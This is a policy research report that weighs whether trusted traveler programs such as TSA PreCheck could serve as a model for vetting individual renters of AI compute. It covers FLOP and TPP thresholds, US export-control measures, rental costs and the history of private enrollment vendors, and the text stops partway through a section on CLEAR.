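# Trusted Traveler Programs as a Model for Vetting Individual Compute Users

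## What trusted traveler programs are and why they might be copied for compute

A trusted traveler program is a voluntary government program that checks people in advance and gives those who pass faster screening when they travel. The United States has five, according to GAO, the auditing office of Congress. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, runs TSA PreCheck. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs Global Entry, NEXUS, SENTRI and FAST. PreCheck and Global Entry are the two that most air travelers encounter.

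Some researchers now want the companies that rent out computing power for artificial intelligence to verify the identities of their largest customers. Trusted traveler programs are relevant because they are a long-running example of a government checking individuals once and then letting them through many times.

### What members get

PreCheck speeds up airport security. Members use separate lanes, keep their belts and light jackets on, and leave laptops and small containers of liquid in their bags. TSA says about 99 percent of them wait less than ten minutes, while its goal for the ordinary line is 30 minutes or less. Members were also exempt from taking off their shoes, but TSA dropped that requirement for everyone in July 2025, according to Axios' *PreCheck perks still worth it as TSA loosens security* (2025). The value of membership therefore depends partly on how slow and intrusive the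 ordinary line is, which TSA can change at any time.

Global Entry speeds up the border check on arrival in the United States. At San Francisco's airport, according to SFO, members go to a dedicated lane, where a machine photographs them to verify their membership and a CBP officer confirms that the process is complete. Joining Global Entry is more demanding than joining PreCheck because applicants must interview with a CBP officer. But Global Entry is open to citizens of some foreign countries, while PreCheck's own application program accepts only US citizens, US nationals and lawful permanent residents. Global Entry members normally get PreCheck screening too.

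TSA's *Supporting Statement A* (2026), a request for approval to collect applicants' data, puts the PreCheck application program at about 22.2 million members in fiscal year 2026 and Global Entry at 16.7 million. The PreCheck figure excludes people, such as members of the armed forces and federal judges, who receive PreCheck screening because another part of the government has already vetted them.

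### Who does what in PreCheck

PreCheck applicants start with one of three private enrollment providers under contract to TSA. The providers, CLEAR, IDEMIA and Telos, together have more than 1,300 enrollment locations. Most applicants enter their details online, then visit a location to show identity and citizenship documents and give fingerprints. The provider sends the data to TSA and the fingerprints to the FBI, which supplies any matching criminal record.

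TSA then carries out what it calls a security threat assessment. It checks the applicant against law enforcement, immigration, regulatory and intelligence records and judges whether the person is low risk. TSA "makes the final decision" on eligibility, and the enrollment provider, which earns money from each application, has no say in it.

A successful applicant receives a Known Traveler Number and adds it to flight bookings. The number is valid for up to five years, so members don't have to reapply for each flight. After approval, the FBI continues to compare members' fingerprints with new criminal records, which is known as recurrent vetting, through a service called Rap Back. TSA does not guarantee anyone expedited screening and can pick any member at random for fuller screening.

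People who never enroll in PreCheck can still fly after waiting in the ordinary line and going through the ordinary search. Members can skip part of that search. PreCheck therefore differs from a pilot's license or a permit to buy explosives, because people without those approvals are refused entirely.

### The security argument

The usual argument for these programs is that they help screeners direct their limited attention. Its legal basis is the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which became law in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks. The act authorizes TSA to set up trusted passenger programs so that screeners can, in the wording TSA quotes, "focus on those passengers who should be subject to more extensive screening."

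David Pekoske, then the head of TSA, gave the same reasoning when the agency announced that PreCheck had reached ten million members (TSA, 2020): the more people enroll, the more resources are left for those more likely to pose a risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Trusted Traveler Programs* is a little more careful, describing the remaining passengers as people whose risk is *unknown* and the programs as a tool for managing that uncertainty. Most people in the ordinary line are also harmless, but they haven't given the government a reason to think so.

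Suppose a checkpoint has 1,000 minutes of officers' time for 1,000 passengers, or one minute each. If 400 of them are members and need only half a minute each, they take up 200 minutes. That leaves 800 minutes for the other 600 passengers, about whom the officers know little. Each of them can get 80 seconds, a third more than before, without any increase in the officers' total time.

This improves security only if two conditions hold. First, members must be less dangerous than other passengers and remain so, since anyone dangerous who gets in now faces half the scrutiny. Second, the agency must spend the saved minutes on the other 600. If it shortens the lines or cuts staff instead, travelers gain convenience but security doesn't improve. The program's design doesn't guarantee either condition, so both need evidence.

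The first attempt at the present arrangement, Registered Traveler, began with two sets of pilots in 2004 and 2005, continued with what TSA called an interoperability pilot, and later collapsed. PreCheck started in 2011. In July 2013, a notice in the Federal Register (2013) described a version for people who apply on their own initiative, and TSA (2013) set a fee for it effective December 4. Private companies handle enrollment for this version, the PreCheck Application Program, which TSA dates to December 2013.

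### Compute providers and know-your-customer checks

"Compute" is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and a total in FLOP measures how much work went into a training run. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the sum that a provider would do for each customer:

FLOP used = peak FLOP per second of one chip × share of that peak in use × seconds running × number of chips

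A customer who runs 1,000 chips for 30 days, each at 40 percent of a peak of 10^15 operations per second, performs about 10^24 operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulatory proposals often cite 10^25 operations as a level for closer scrutiny. To reach that level, the customer would need ten times as many chips for the same 30 days, or the same chips for ten months.

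Few developers own chips on that scale. Most rent them from a compute provider, usually a cloud company such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) uses the term "compute provider" for any entity that provides access to computing power and infrastructure.

One reason to put the checks at the hardware is that compute is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) contrasts it with data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and share. Large amounts of compute sit in data centers that are hard to hide, and their owners can keep people out and measure at least how much computing goes on inside. Renting adds more control, because a provider can cut off a customer's access at any moment, whereas an exporter can't take back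 a chip once it has left the country.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are how a company identifies a customer and assesses the risk that customer poses. They come from banking, where many countries require them to combat money laundering and terrorist financing, according to Lawfare. US banks must run these checks on their customers and examine riskier ones more closely. When the customer is a company, the bank must find out which people ultimately own it. The bank must also keep monitoring the account and report suspicious activity to the government.

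Banking also shows how such rules can fail. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people broke large sums into smaller ones and spread them over several days or accounts, a practice known as structuring. Compute users could split up large workloads in the same way.

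BlueDot Impact, an organization that runs courses on AI safety, distinguishes two checks of this kind for AI. A compute provider can check the developers who rent its chips, and an AI company can check the people who use its finished models. The main reason for wanting checks on compute as well is that someone who rents chips can build or alter a model without any AI company supervising its use.

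### What Egan and Heim proposed in 2023

Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, started from a gap in US export controls. The United States had restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese firm could still rent the same chips over the internet. US providers did not have to verify who their customers were before giving them access.

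Egan and Heim argued against a blanket ban on such rentals because they expected it to make US companies lose business and push China toward its own suppliers. They wanted the government to require KYC checks above a compute threshold. They thought the checks would help with export controls and also show officials which organizations were training the most capable models, and give them a point at which to enforce any later safety rules.

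They suggested setting the first threshold at roughly the amount of compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year, and revising it regularly. The provider would not have to look at anyone's code or data, because providers already bill by the chip-hour and chip-hours can be converted into FLOP. The provider would keep a running total for each customer and send warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

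The proposed file on each customer would resemble a bank's file on a business client. It would contain proof of incorporation, a list of directors and a general statement of what the compute was for. It would also give the names, dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of key personnel and beneficial owners (people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it). Providers would check this information against government lists and report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile. A new unit in the Department of Commerce would run the scheme.

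This design includes individuals only as officers and owners of a company. That was reasonable given the threshold. Egan and Heim cited an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, and purchases of that size normally involve contracts and sales teams. Egan and Heim also expected nearly all customers to fall either far below the threshold or well above it. An individual developer would almost always have been below it and would not have had to provide anything under the scheme.

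Cloud providers can count chip-hours much more easily than they can tell what the chips are doing, because they promise their customers confidentiality and sometimes make it technically impossible to look. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and other researchers, concludes that providers can probably use data they already hold to distinguish the training of a large model from its everyday use, though more detailed verification would need further technical work.

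Structuring, in which a customer divides a project among several providers to stay under the threshold at each, looks harder to deal with. Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information, but US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell one another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists the problem as a limit of KYC for compute, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that audits of customers' compute would probably need an information-sharing platform to be effective.

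Governments have taken up parts of the idea. The US Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring cloud providers to identify their customers, which was still not final in March 2025. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes know-your-customer (KYC) screening as a condition for licenses to export certain chips to China.

### The question for compute

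Could a government-approved personal credential, issued through private companies, let an individual developer obtain large amounts of compute with fewer checks at each purchase?

No published proposal appears to work out how a trusted traveler program would apply to compute. Egan and Heim took banking as their model, in which each bank checks its own new customers. Under PreCheck, by contrast, one agency vets a person, and many airlines and airports rely on its decision. Conclusions about a similar credential for compute are therefore inferences from the record of the travel programs and a few related schemes.

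The closest of those schemes to a trusted traveler program came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. In 2024 BIS extended its Validated End User program to data centers. A data center that met strict security requirements in advance could receive US chips under one general authorization, without a separate license for each shipment. The arrangement is almost the same as for trusted travelers, except that BIS approves data centers rather than individual people.

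Other authors come closer to vetting people. Al Ramiah and colleagues include KYC checks on compute buyers in a "Compute Pause Button," a set of mechanisms for stopping dangerously large training runs, so they want to restrict access rather than speed it up. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes three tiers of checks for users of AI protein-design tools. It relies on research institutions to vouch for their members, which is little help to a developer who works alone.

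The travel model might help detect structuring, the splitting of purchases to stay under a threshold. A Known Traveler Number belongs to the passenger and works with every participating airline. If developers had to present a similar personal number to every compute provider, someone could link their purchases from different companies and add them up. PreCheck doesn't need a total, because a member's tenth flight is no more dangerous than the first. With compute, the danger may lie in the total, so someone would have to keep a running count for each credential.

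## Deciding who must be vetted and what approval gives them

Travelers can fly without applying to PreCheck, so the program is voluntary. This also limits the harm when TSA wrongly rejects an applicant, because that person can still use the ordinary line. Designers of a similar scheme for compute would have to decide early what developers can rent without approval, because that determines how much they gain from being approved.

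### Three ways to treat people without approval

A compute provider could put unapproved customers through ordinary checks, cap how much compute they can rent, or refuse to serve them. No government has tried any of these on individual developers, so what follows is mostly inference, with a few precedents from export control.

Ordinary checks come closest to the travel model. Anyone could rent any amount, but a customer without a credential would have to show identity documents, explain the project and wait while the provider's staff reviewed the order. A customer with a credential would skip most of that, so approval would only save time.

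Compute has no equivalent of the slow airport line that trusted travelers skip. An American who wants a few hundred chips today has to answer only the questions the provider chooses to ask, which may be mostly about payment. The government would have to create ordinary checks before it could offer anyone relief from them. If those checks were light, few people would bother to enroll, because membership would spare them little. PreCheck lost one of its benefits this way when TSA let all passengers keep their shoes on.

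Airport officers can also search a stranger's bag, but compute providers have no check that direct. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that providers cannot currently find out what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Ordinary checks on compute would therefore depend largely on who the customer is and what the customer says about the project. A credential would certify much the same information, so its main advantage would be that the customer had to supply it only once.

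Under a cap, unapproved customers could rent up to a set amount of compute without much trouble, and approval would let them rent more. A precedent in export control is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide but exempted small quantities. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, the exemption covered up to 26,900,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of chip computing power, per recipient per calendar year. That is about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Commerce never enforced the rule and has now formally rescinded it.

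A cap on individuals would be harder to run than that one. An exporter ships chips to a named recipient at an address, whereas a person can split an order among several cloud companies. Preventing this requires some identity check on everyone, including the people the cap is supposed to exempt. Without that check, the cap only limits each account. Large cloud companies already set such limits for new customers for commercial reasons, and anyone willing to open more accounts can avoid them.

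The strictest rule is a cap of zero, under which people without approval cannot use chips above some grade. The credential is then a license, and the comparison with PreCheck mostly fails because enrollment is no longer voluntary. An applicant whom the government wrongly rejects can't do the work, or at least can't do it with a provider that follows the rules, so applicants need a much better appeals process than travelers have. *Governing Through the Cloud* says providers could act as "enforcers" by, among other things, restricting access for customers who lack a license as an AI developer. Denying access gives people the strongest reason to move abroad, and the paper warns that AI work will go to countries with looser rules unless oversight is multilateral.

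Egan and Heim's threshold let customers use compute below it without checks and refused those above it who skipped them. For individuals, a similar arrangement looks more workable than either a pure fast lane or a general license, because it leaves most small users alone and gives people who want more compute a reason to apply.

### What US rules require as of December 2026

Three federal measures come close to this subject, but none would require an individual American developer to get approval before renting chips in the United States.

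The oldest is the Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024, which would have required US cloud companies to run a Customer Identification Program. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes a plan under which providers would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. The proposal drew on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. An order from January 2021 had also called for the identity checks, so the proposal kept part of its legal basis. Commerce had not finalized it by March 2025. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), a review by the law firm Freshfields of the limits on remote access as of July, does not mention it among the rules in force.

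Even a rule about foreign customers would affect domestic ones somewhat, because a provider has to find out who is domestic before it can exempt them. An American developer might have had to show a passport or driver's license just to be exempted. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposed that providers also record and validate domestic customers, but only those using compute at the frontier of AI development.

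The Remote Access Security Act would address a gap in the export-control statute by giving BIS explicit power to regulate the rental of computing power over a network. BIS concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power this way, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another Wiley summary. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*.

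The House and Senate texts differ in a way that matters for individuals. The House version, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), covers access by any "foreign person" from somewhere other than where the chip is, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk. It sets no minimum amount of compute. Export-control law treats most people in the country on student or work visas as foreign persons, but not US citizens or permanent residents. The House text therefore appears to let BIS write a rule broad enough to cover a graduate student from India who lives in Boston and rents chips in Virginia.

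The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is narrower, covering only a "foreign person of concern" who connects from outside the United States. The term includes the governments of certain countries, companies based there and people subject to those governments' jurisdiction. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, lists the countries as China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea. This version would not cover the student in Boston or any American at home.

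IAPS objects to a different limit in the Senate bill, which covers only the rental of basic infrastructure. A customer could train the same model through a managed service, where the provider runs more of the software, and the bill would not apply. A threshold for individuals would have the same problem, since a person who wants to avoid it could look for a service that the definition leaves out.

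The Senate had apparently not passed the bill by late 2026. In July, Freshfields wrote that it was awaiting a vote and might become law as part of the annual defense bill. On November 17, Morales (2026) still referred to a pending Senate bill, without naming it, in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

Without waiting for Congress, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. It requires chip exporters to get a license if they know that the chips will go to an overseas data center that provides "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote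 Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP, added up across data centers that operate as one network. Data centers that were already supplying that much to such companies have 90 days to get a license.

The threshold could still change, because BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that BIS used a procedure that let it skip the usual round of comments beforehand.

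The headquarters test doesn't fit individuals, because a person has no headquarters. An American developer renting from an American data center meets none of the rule's criteria. The rule might still affect some Americans indirectly, because BIS expects data centers to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. A founder in Texas who rents from a data center in Malaysia, for example, could face questions about Chinese investors.

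All three measures sort customers by nationality, although the dangers they address have little to do with nationality. BIS justifies the interim rule partly by the use of advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and disrupt computer networks. The Senate bill mentions models that make it much easier to build biological or chemical weapons, and models that evade human control. An American could train such a model too. Congress would probably have to pass a new law before the government could require approval of domestic developers, because export-control law mainly covers what leaves the country and who abroad can use it.

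### What the thresholds cost

The TPP of a chip is, roughly, its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 and still serves as a common yardstick, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a rating of about 15,800. The interim rule's threshold is then

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

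Assuming an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, 760 of them cost about $1,900 an hour, or $1.4 million for a month of 730 hours. Prices vary by provider and contract length, and every dollar figure here changes in proportion to the hourly price. Newer chips have higher ratings, so fewer are needed to reach the threshold.

TPP measures a cluster's speed, while most proposals for overseeing AI training set thresholds on the total number of operations, in FLOP. The two measures can rank the same customers in opposite order. Someone who rents 760 H100s for a week exceeds the interim rule's threshold and, at 40 percent of peak speed, performs about 2 × 10^23 operations. Someone who rents 700 for a year stays under the threshold but performs almost 50 times as many. An individual could therefore avoid a limit on speed alone by running a smaller cluster for longer. A limit on total operations would eventually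 catch that person, provided somebody kept a running count.

At 40 percent of peak, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a dollar buys about 5.7 × 10^17 operations. A developer with $50,000 can afford about 3 × 10^22 operations. The table repeats this calculation for a range of possible thresholds. Its last column is a judgment based on the prices, because there seems to be no published count of individual customers by purchase size.

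| Threshold (FLOP) | Rental cost | H100s running for one month | Individuals likely to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | $1,750 | 1 | Students and hobbyists |
| 10^22 | $17,500 | 10 | Serious hobbyists, researchers with small grants |
| 10^23 | $175,000 | 100 | Well-funded researchers, founders, some wealthy people |
| 10^24 | $1.75 million | 960 | A few founders and very wealthy people |
| 10^25 | $17.5 million | 9,600 | Almost nobody acting alone |
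| 10^26 | $175 million | 96,000 | Effectively nobody |

The people who could plausibly need individual vetting mostly fall in the three rows from 10^22 to 10^24. Below that range, a scheme would have to vet enormous numbers of people spending about as much as they might on a laptop. Above it, the customer is almost certainly an organization. *Governing Through the Cloud* likewise describes its targets as customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

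The price of compute does not reliably show who can get it. Universities, governments and cloud companies give it away as grants and credits, so a doctoral student can use far more than they could afford. Criminals can pay with stolen cards or break into other people's cloud accounts. Checking a renter's identity does little to stop criminals from using a hijacked account, because the account belongs to a legitimate customer, unless the provider also checks who is using it.

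### Which harms a low threshold would address

A threshold low enough to cover individuals makes sense only if they can do something dangerous with that much compute. That depends on whether they run an existing model, modify one or train a new one.

Running a model takes very little computation. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers that training sets) for each token, or fragment of a word, that it produces. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.4 × 10^20 operations to write a billion tokens, or several thousand books' worth of text. At the prices above, that costs about $250, though it would cost a few times more in practice because chips usually run further below their peak when they generate text. A person who wants help with a crime needs a tiny fraction of a billion tokens, which would fall below any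 compute threshold that a government could realistically administer. An AI company that hosts a model can vet its users, but nobody is in that position when a person downloads a model and runs it on rented chips.

Modifying a model costs more but is still cheap. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and people can use it to remove a model's refusals as well as to make the model more useful. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For the same 70-billion-parameter model and 100 million tokens of examples, the sum is

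6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP

which costs about $75. Even if a clumsy setup made it ten times as expensive, it would be well below the lowest row of the table. To catch this kind of fine-tuning, the government would have to vet more or less everyone who rents an AI chip for a weekend. People with smaller models could avoid the whole scheme by using a gaming computer at home.

Frontier training, the creation of models as capable as the best in existence, is at the other extreme. Most proposals for KYC checks on compute are mainly about this kind of training, which no individual could afford at costs like those in the bottom rows. Vetting individuals would add almost nothing there, except as a way to check the people who run a company.

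The case for vetting individuals is strongest in the middle of the table, though still limited. For $175,000, a developer could train the 70-billion-parameter model on roughly 240 billion more tokens, which is plausibly enough to teach it a new specialty and goes well beyond removing its refusals. The same money could instead pay for training a specialized model from scratch. Executive Order 14110 covered this possibility for biology by setting a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, compared with a general threshold of 10^26. A well-funded individual could reach the lower threshold. The compute needed for a given ability also falls over time, so more people will be able to do dangerous things below any fixed threshold.

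A threshold of 10^23 for biology would require providers to know which customers are doing biology, and they generally can't see that. They would have to rely on what customers declare or apply 10^23 to everyone. Applying it to everyone is simpler and harder to evade, but it would also mean vetting many researchers whose work poses no special risk, such as those training chatbots or image generators. That is tolerable if approval is quick and inexpensive but hard to justify if it takes months.

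### Vetting people or vetting companies

Nearly all existing proposals vet companies. This makes sense because large customers are few and account for most of the compute that could go into a frontier model. *Governing Through the Cloud* gives this as a reason to regulate through compute providers, since the burden would fall on a small set of customers.

Companies also leave records that a seller can check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes how a seller can search corporate filings for hidden links to restricted firms and compare a customer's stated purpose with its line of business. If a furniture company orders a thousand AI chips, the seller has an obvious reason to ask why. The same comparison is much less useful for vetting a person, because a furniture salesman who trains models in the evenings is no more suspicious than other hobbyists.

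A company can also supervise its own users. BIS's January 2026 rule on chip exports depends on this. The company that receives the chips must run "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized people from using them remotely, and the license applicant must list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. BIS examines one company, which in turn examines what may be thousands of users. This suits an agency short of staff. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but *Near-Term Verification Methods* doubts that even this would close the gap between the agency's resources and its existing duties. BIS probably could not take on individual applications as well without a separate budget.

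But a company's record may not reveal what its people are doing. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods* reports that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial numbers, to replace machines already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Super Micro is a large, established company, and checks on its filings would have found nothing suspicious.

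Checks on individuals might not have worked better, because a senior employee with a clean past would probably pass an assessment like PreCheck's. Vetting the person might have helped a little afterward, by making it harder for someone caught at one company to get the same access at another.

The better argument for vetting people is that some buyers have no suitable company behind them. A founder may have incorporated last month and have no filings beyond the certificate, and no existing business that a seller could check the order against. An academic has a university, but the university may not know about compute rented with a personal grant, or may not want responsibility for it. An independent researcher has neither a company nor a university. If providers accept only customers with an established corporate record, these people will have to find a sponsor, accept a delay or stay below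 the threshold. Some will do useful safety research or start competitors to the large AI companies, so a rule that shuts them out does harm even if it stops some misuse.

They could form companies, which in most US states takes a few days and a few hundred dollars. But a malicious customer can do that just as easily, and a provider learns very little from a week-old company. The only useful information is about the people who own and run it, whom Egan and Heim's proposed file already covered, so vetting a very young company is nearly the same as vetting its founder.

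A sensible compute scheme would vet an organization if it has a record and controls its users' access, and otherwise vet the individual user. PreCheck already does something similar for members of the armed forces, who don't have to apply on their own. A university or an established company could vouch for its researchers in the same way, provided it accepted some responsibility for what they did.

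The people left to apply individually would be founders, independent researchers and academics working outside their institutions who want between about $20,000 and a few million dollars' worth of compute. Nobody knows how many there are, but they are certainly far fewer than PreCheck's 22 million members. Each would therefore have to pay a larger share of the program's running costs, unless providers or taxpayers covered them.

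## Enrolling applicants through private companies

After a government decides who needs approval, someone has to check each applicant's documents and take their fingerprints. TSA leaves this to private companies, as it did in Registered Traveler, the program that came before PreCheck. Companies in this business have lost control of applicants' data, gone bankrupt, and escorted people to security without confirming who they were, though the last of these happened in a private service separate from PreCheck.

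### A PreCheck enrollment from start to finish

According to TSA, about 80 percent of new applicants begin online, spending just under two minutes entering their details before they visit an enrollment location. The other 20 percent complete the whole process at the enrollment location.

At the counter, the applicant shows identity and citizenship or immigration documents. Since May 2025, new applicants can use a state driver's license only if it meets the federal REAL ID standard. The applicant also confirms any details entered online, gives fingerprints and has a photograph taken. These steps take an average of 4.74 minutes for people who started online and 5.75 minutes for those who didn't. TSA estimates another 10 minutes for waiting and 40 for the round trip, so travel takes up most of the hour an applicant spends enrolling.

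TSA says a "significant number" of applicants are turned away because they lack valid documents, mostly people who walked up to an airport counter on impulse. IDEMIA sells an optional service that confirms a birth certificate electronically while the applicant waits. TSA may also let people upload documents later, and it expects some people to enroll remotely under supervision.

The provider can compare an applicant's documents with public records and commercial databases, and TSA can check passport details against State Department data through CBP. The completed file then goes to TSA and the FBI.

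Global Entry adds an interview with a CBP officer and accepts fewer types of documents. TSA's comparison lists only a US passport or a machine-readable permanent resident card. TSA considered using Global Entry's process when it designed the PreCheck application program, but decided against it partly because it could adapt its existing systems for vetting transportation workers and hazardous materials drivers at much lower cost. An interview lets an officer ask about anything odd in an application, which isn't possible in a five-minute appointment for collecting data. However, the government needs enough officers to interview every applicant.

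Under a partnership that began in 2025, CBP can reuse a PreCheck member's fingerprints when that person applies to Global Entry.

### Registered Traveler and its customers' data

Private companies had a much larger role in Registered Traveler. In *The Future of the Registered Traveler Program* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2010), TSA official John Sammon testified that the agency had lost enthusiasm for the program after the July 2005 London bombings, because the bombers had not been on any watch list. TSA put its own resources elsewhere and announced an industry-led version in February 2006.

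Companies enrolled travelers, stored their data, issued membership cards and ran the stations where members proved their identity before security screening. TSA approved the technical standards and checked applicants' names. The largest company, Verified Identity Pass, operated as Clear at 18 of the 22 participating airports.

TSA dealt directly with the airports and airlines that sponsored these companies, which complicated its oversight when a Clear laptop disappeared from San Francisco's airport on July 26, 2008. The laptop held unencrypted data on about 33,000 customers, according to TSA (2008). Clear explained in Business Travel News' *Missing Laptop Spurs TSA Suspension Of Clear Reg. Traveler Enrollments* that most of them had signed up online but had not yet enrolled in person, so they were not yet members.

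TSA learned of the loss only about a week later, according to MPR News' *Homeland insecurity* (2008). It suspended new enrollments and required an independent audit before Clear could resume them. The laptop then turned up in a locked cabinet in the same office it had disappeared from. Investigators thought someone had probably stolen and returned it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TSA computer stolen, returned*.

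TSA explained in a blog post, *Encryption Is the Issue In Case of Missing Laptop* (2008), that the airport was responsible for making sure its vendors had an approved information security program. TSA could step in when a vendor broke the rules, but it left prevention to the airport, which is an odd choice to supervise how a technology company encrypts its laptops.

Four days after the laptop disappeared, TSA announced that it would end the pilot and stop assessing Registered Traveler applicants. Sammon explained to Congress that the watch-list check applicants paid for was essentially the same one every passenger gets when buying a ticket. The companies could continue to operate, but they were now selling only a shorter wait.

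Clear closed on June 22, 2009, after Verified Identity Pass failed to reach an agreement with its main creditor. The company offered members no refunds, according to Business Travel News' *Largest Registered Traveler Co. Ceases Operations*. The other participating companies had also stopped operating by mid-July.

Members then had to worry about who would get their fingerprints and iris scans. *Airport Security Program Closes Operations* (2009), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, warned that creditors might claim the data in a bankruptcy and that Clear's privacy policy did not cover this possibility. In August, a federal judge barred Verified Identity Pass from selling or transferring the data, according to Nextgov's *Judge* (2009).

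The data was still transferred, with some protections. A bankruptcy court approved the sale of Clear to Alclear, which revived the brand. Business Travel News' *Court Supports Proposed Sale Of Registered Traveler Assets* reported that former members had 30 days to opt out and have their biometric data destroyed. The court treated silence as consent. Clear had more than 180,000 active members when it shut down. The instructions went out by email, according to the company's privacy policy (CLEAR, 2010), so anyone who missed the message could have had their fingerprints passed to a company they had never dealt with.

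TSA and an airport executives' association also held copies of the data. TSA deleted its copy in August 2009, but the association still ran the central database that let members of one company use another's lanes. TSA wanted that copy deleted too, because nobody was using it and it might leak. The association replied that deletion would force every member to enroll again if the program restarted. Leaders of the House committee sided with the association, and the data was still there at the committee's hearing that September. Both positions were reasonable, but the question should have been settled before anyone enrolled.

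### From one enrollment provider to three

Before TSA opened PreCheck to the general public, it considered giving companies far more power than they had in Registered Traveler. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, TSA asked for ideas for a system in which a company, such as a data broker, could use commercial data to score people's risk and sell memberships to those who passed. TSA would have to approve the scoring method but would not routinely see the data behind each score.

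The ACLU objected that commercial databases are full of errors and that people who failed would never find out why. It also argued that rating people's trustworthiness was law enforcement's job, if anyone's, and that it might be "pretty close to the worst of all worlds" for the government to act on private companies' ratings. Under the application program that eventually opened, TSA did the assessment itself.

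TSA used one company, Morpho (later IDEMIA), to enroll applicants. The TSA Modernization Act of 2018 required agreements with at least two private companies, to give the public more ways to enroll. The sole-source contract expired that year, but IDEMIA continued enrolling applicants. It had reached 11 million enrollments when Biometric Update's *New service bundles with PreCheck biometrics enrollment expected from Clear, Telos, Idemia* described the plans to add competitors, as the Act required.

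In 2020 TSA chose IDEMIA, Telos and Alclear, the owner of CLEAR. It expected the new companies to start by the end of that year, according to HSToday. Telos started in August 2023 (TSA (2023)) and CLEAR in April 2024 (TSA (2024)). They first had to find locations and build enrollment systems, and TSA had to review the systems' cybersecurity. The pandemic, which sharply reduced air travel in 2020, probably added to the delay. A government that depends on one enrollment company should expect adding another to take years.

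Competition has made enrollment more convenient. When CLEAR joined, IDEMIA had more than 620 centers and Telos had 26, according to Travel Weekly's *Clear named enrollment partner for TSA PreCheck*. The three companies now have more than 1,300 locations, and TSA has cut its estimate of the average round trip from 54 minutes to 40.

IDEMIA also appears to have lost a large part of the market. TSA forecasts how many customers will answer its satisfaction survey and assumes response rates for IDEMIA and Telos. Dividing the forecasts by those rates implies that IDEMIA will handle about 57 percent of enrollments and renewals in fiscal year 2026 and Telos about 11 percent. That leaves about 32 percent for CLEAR, two years after it started.

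The new locations are not necessarily where people most need them. In January 2024 Senators John Thune and Gary Peters complained that many were close to existing centers and that rural areas still had no convenient option. In their letter, published in *Thune, Peters Demand Answers From TSA on Delayed PreCheck Enrollment Expansion* (Office of Sen. John Thune, 2024), they argued that the 2018 law was meant to add to existing services. But a company that earns money per applicant will naturally open where applicants are plentiful, unless its contract requires otherwise.

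### Identity failures in CLEAR's own lanes

The senators also doubted that CLEAR was suitable to enroll people in PreCheck, because of security breaches in its separate private membership service. Members of that service, which cost $189 a year in 2023, prove their identity at a CLEAR kiosk and then go to the front of the security line, but they still go through TSA's physical screening. The breaches occurred before CLEAR began enrolling people in PreCheck for TSA.

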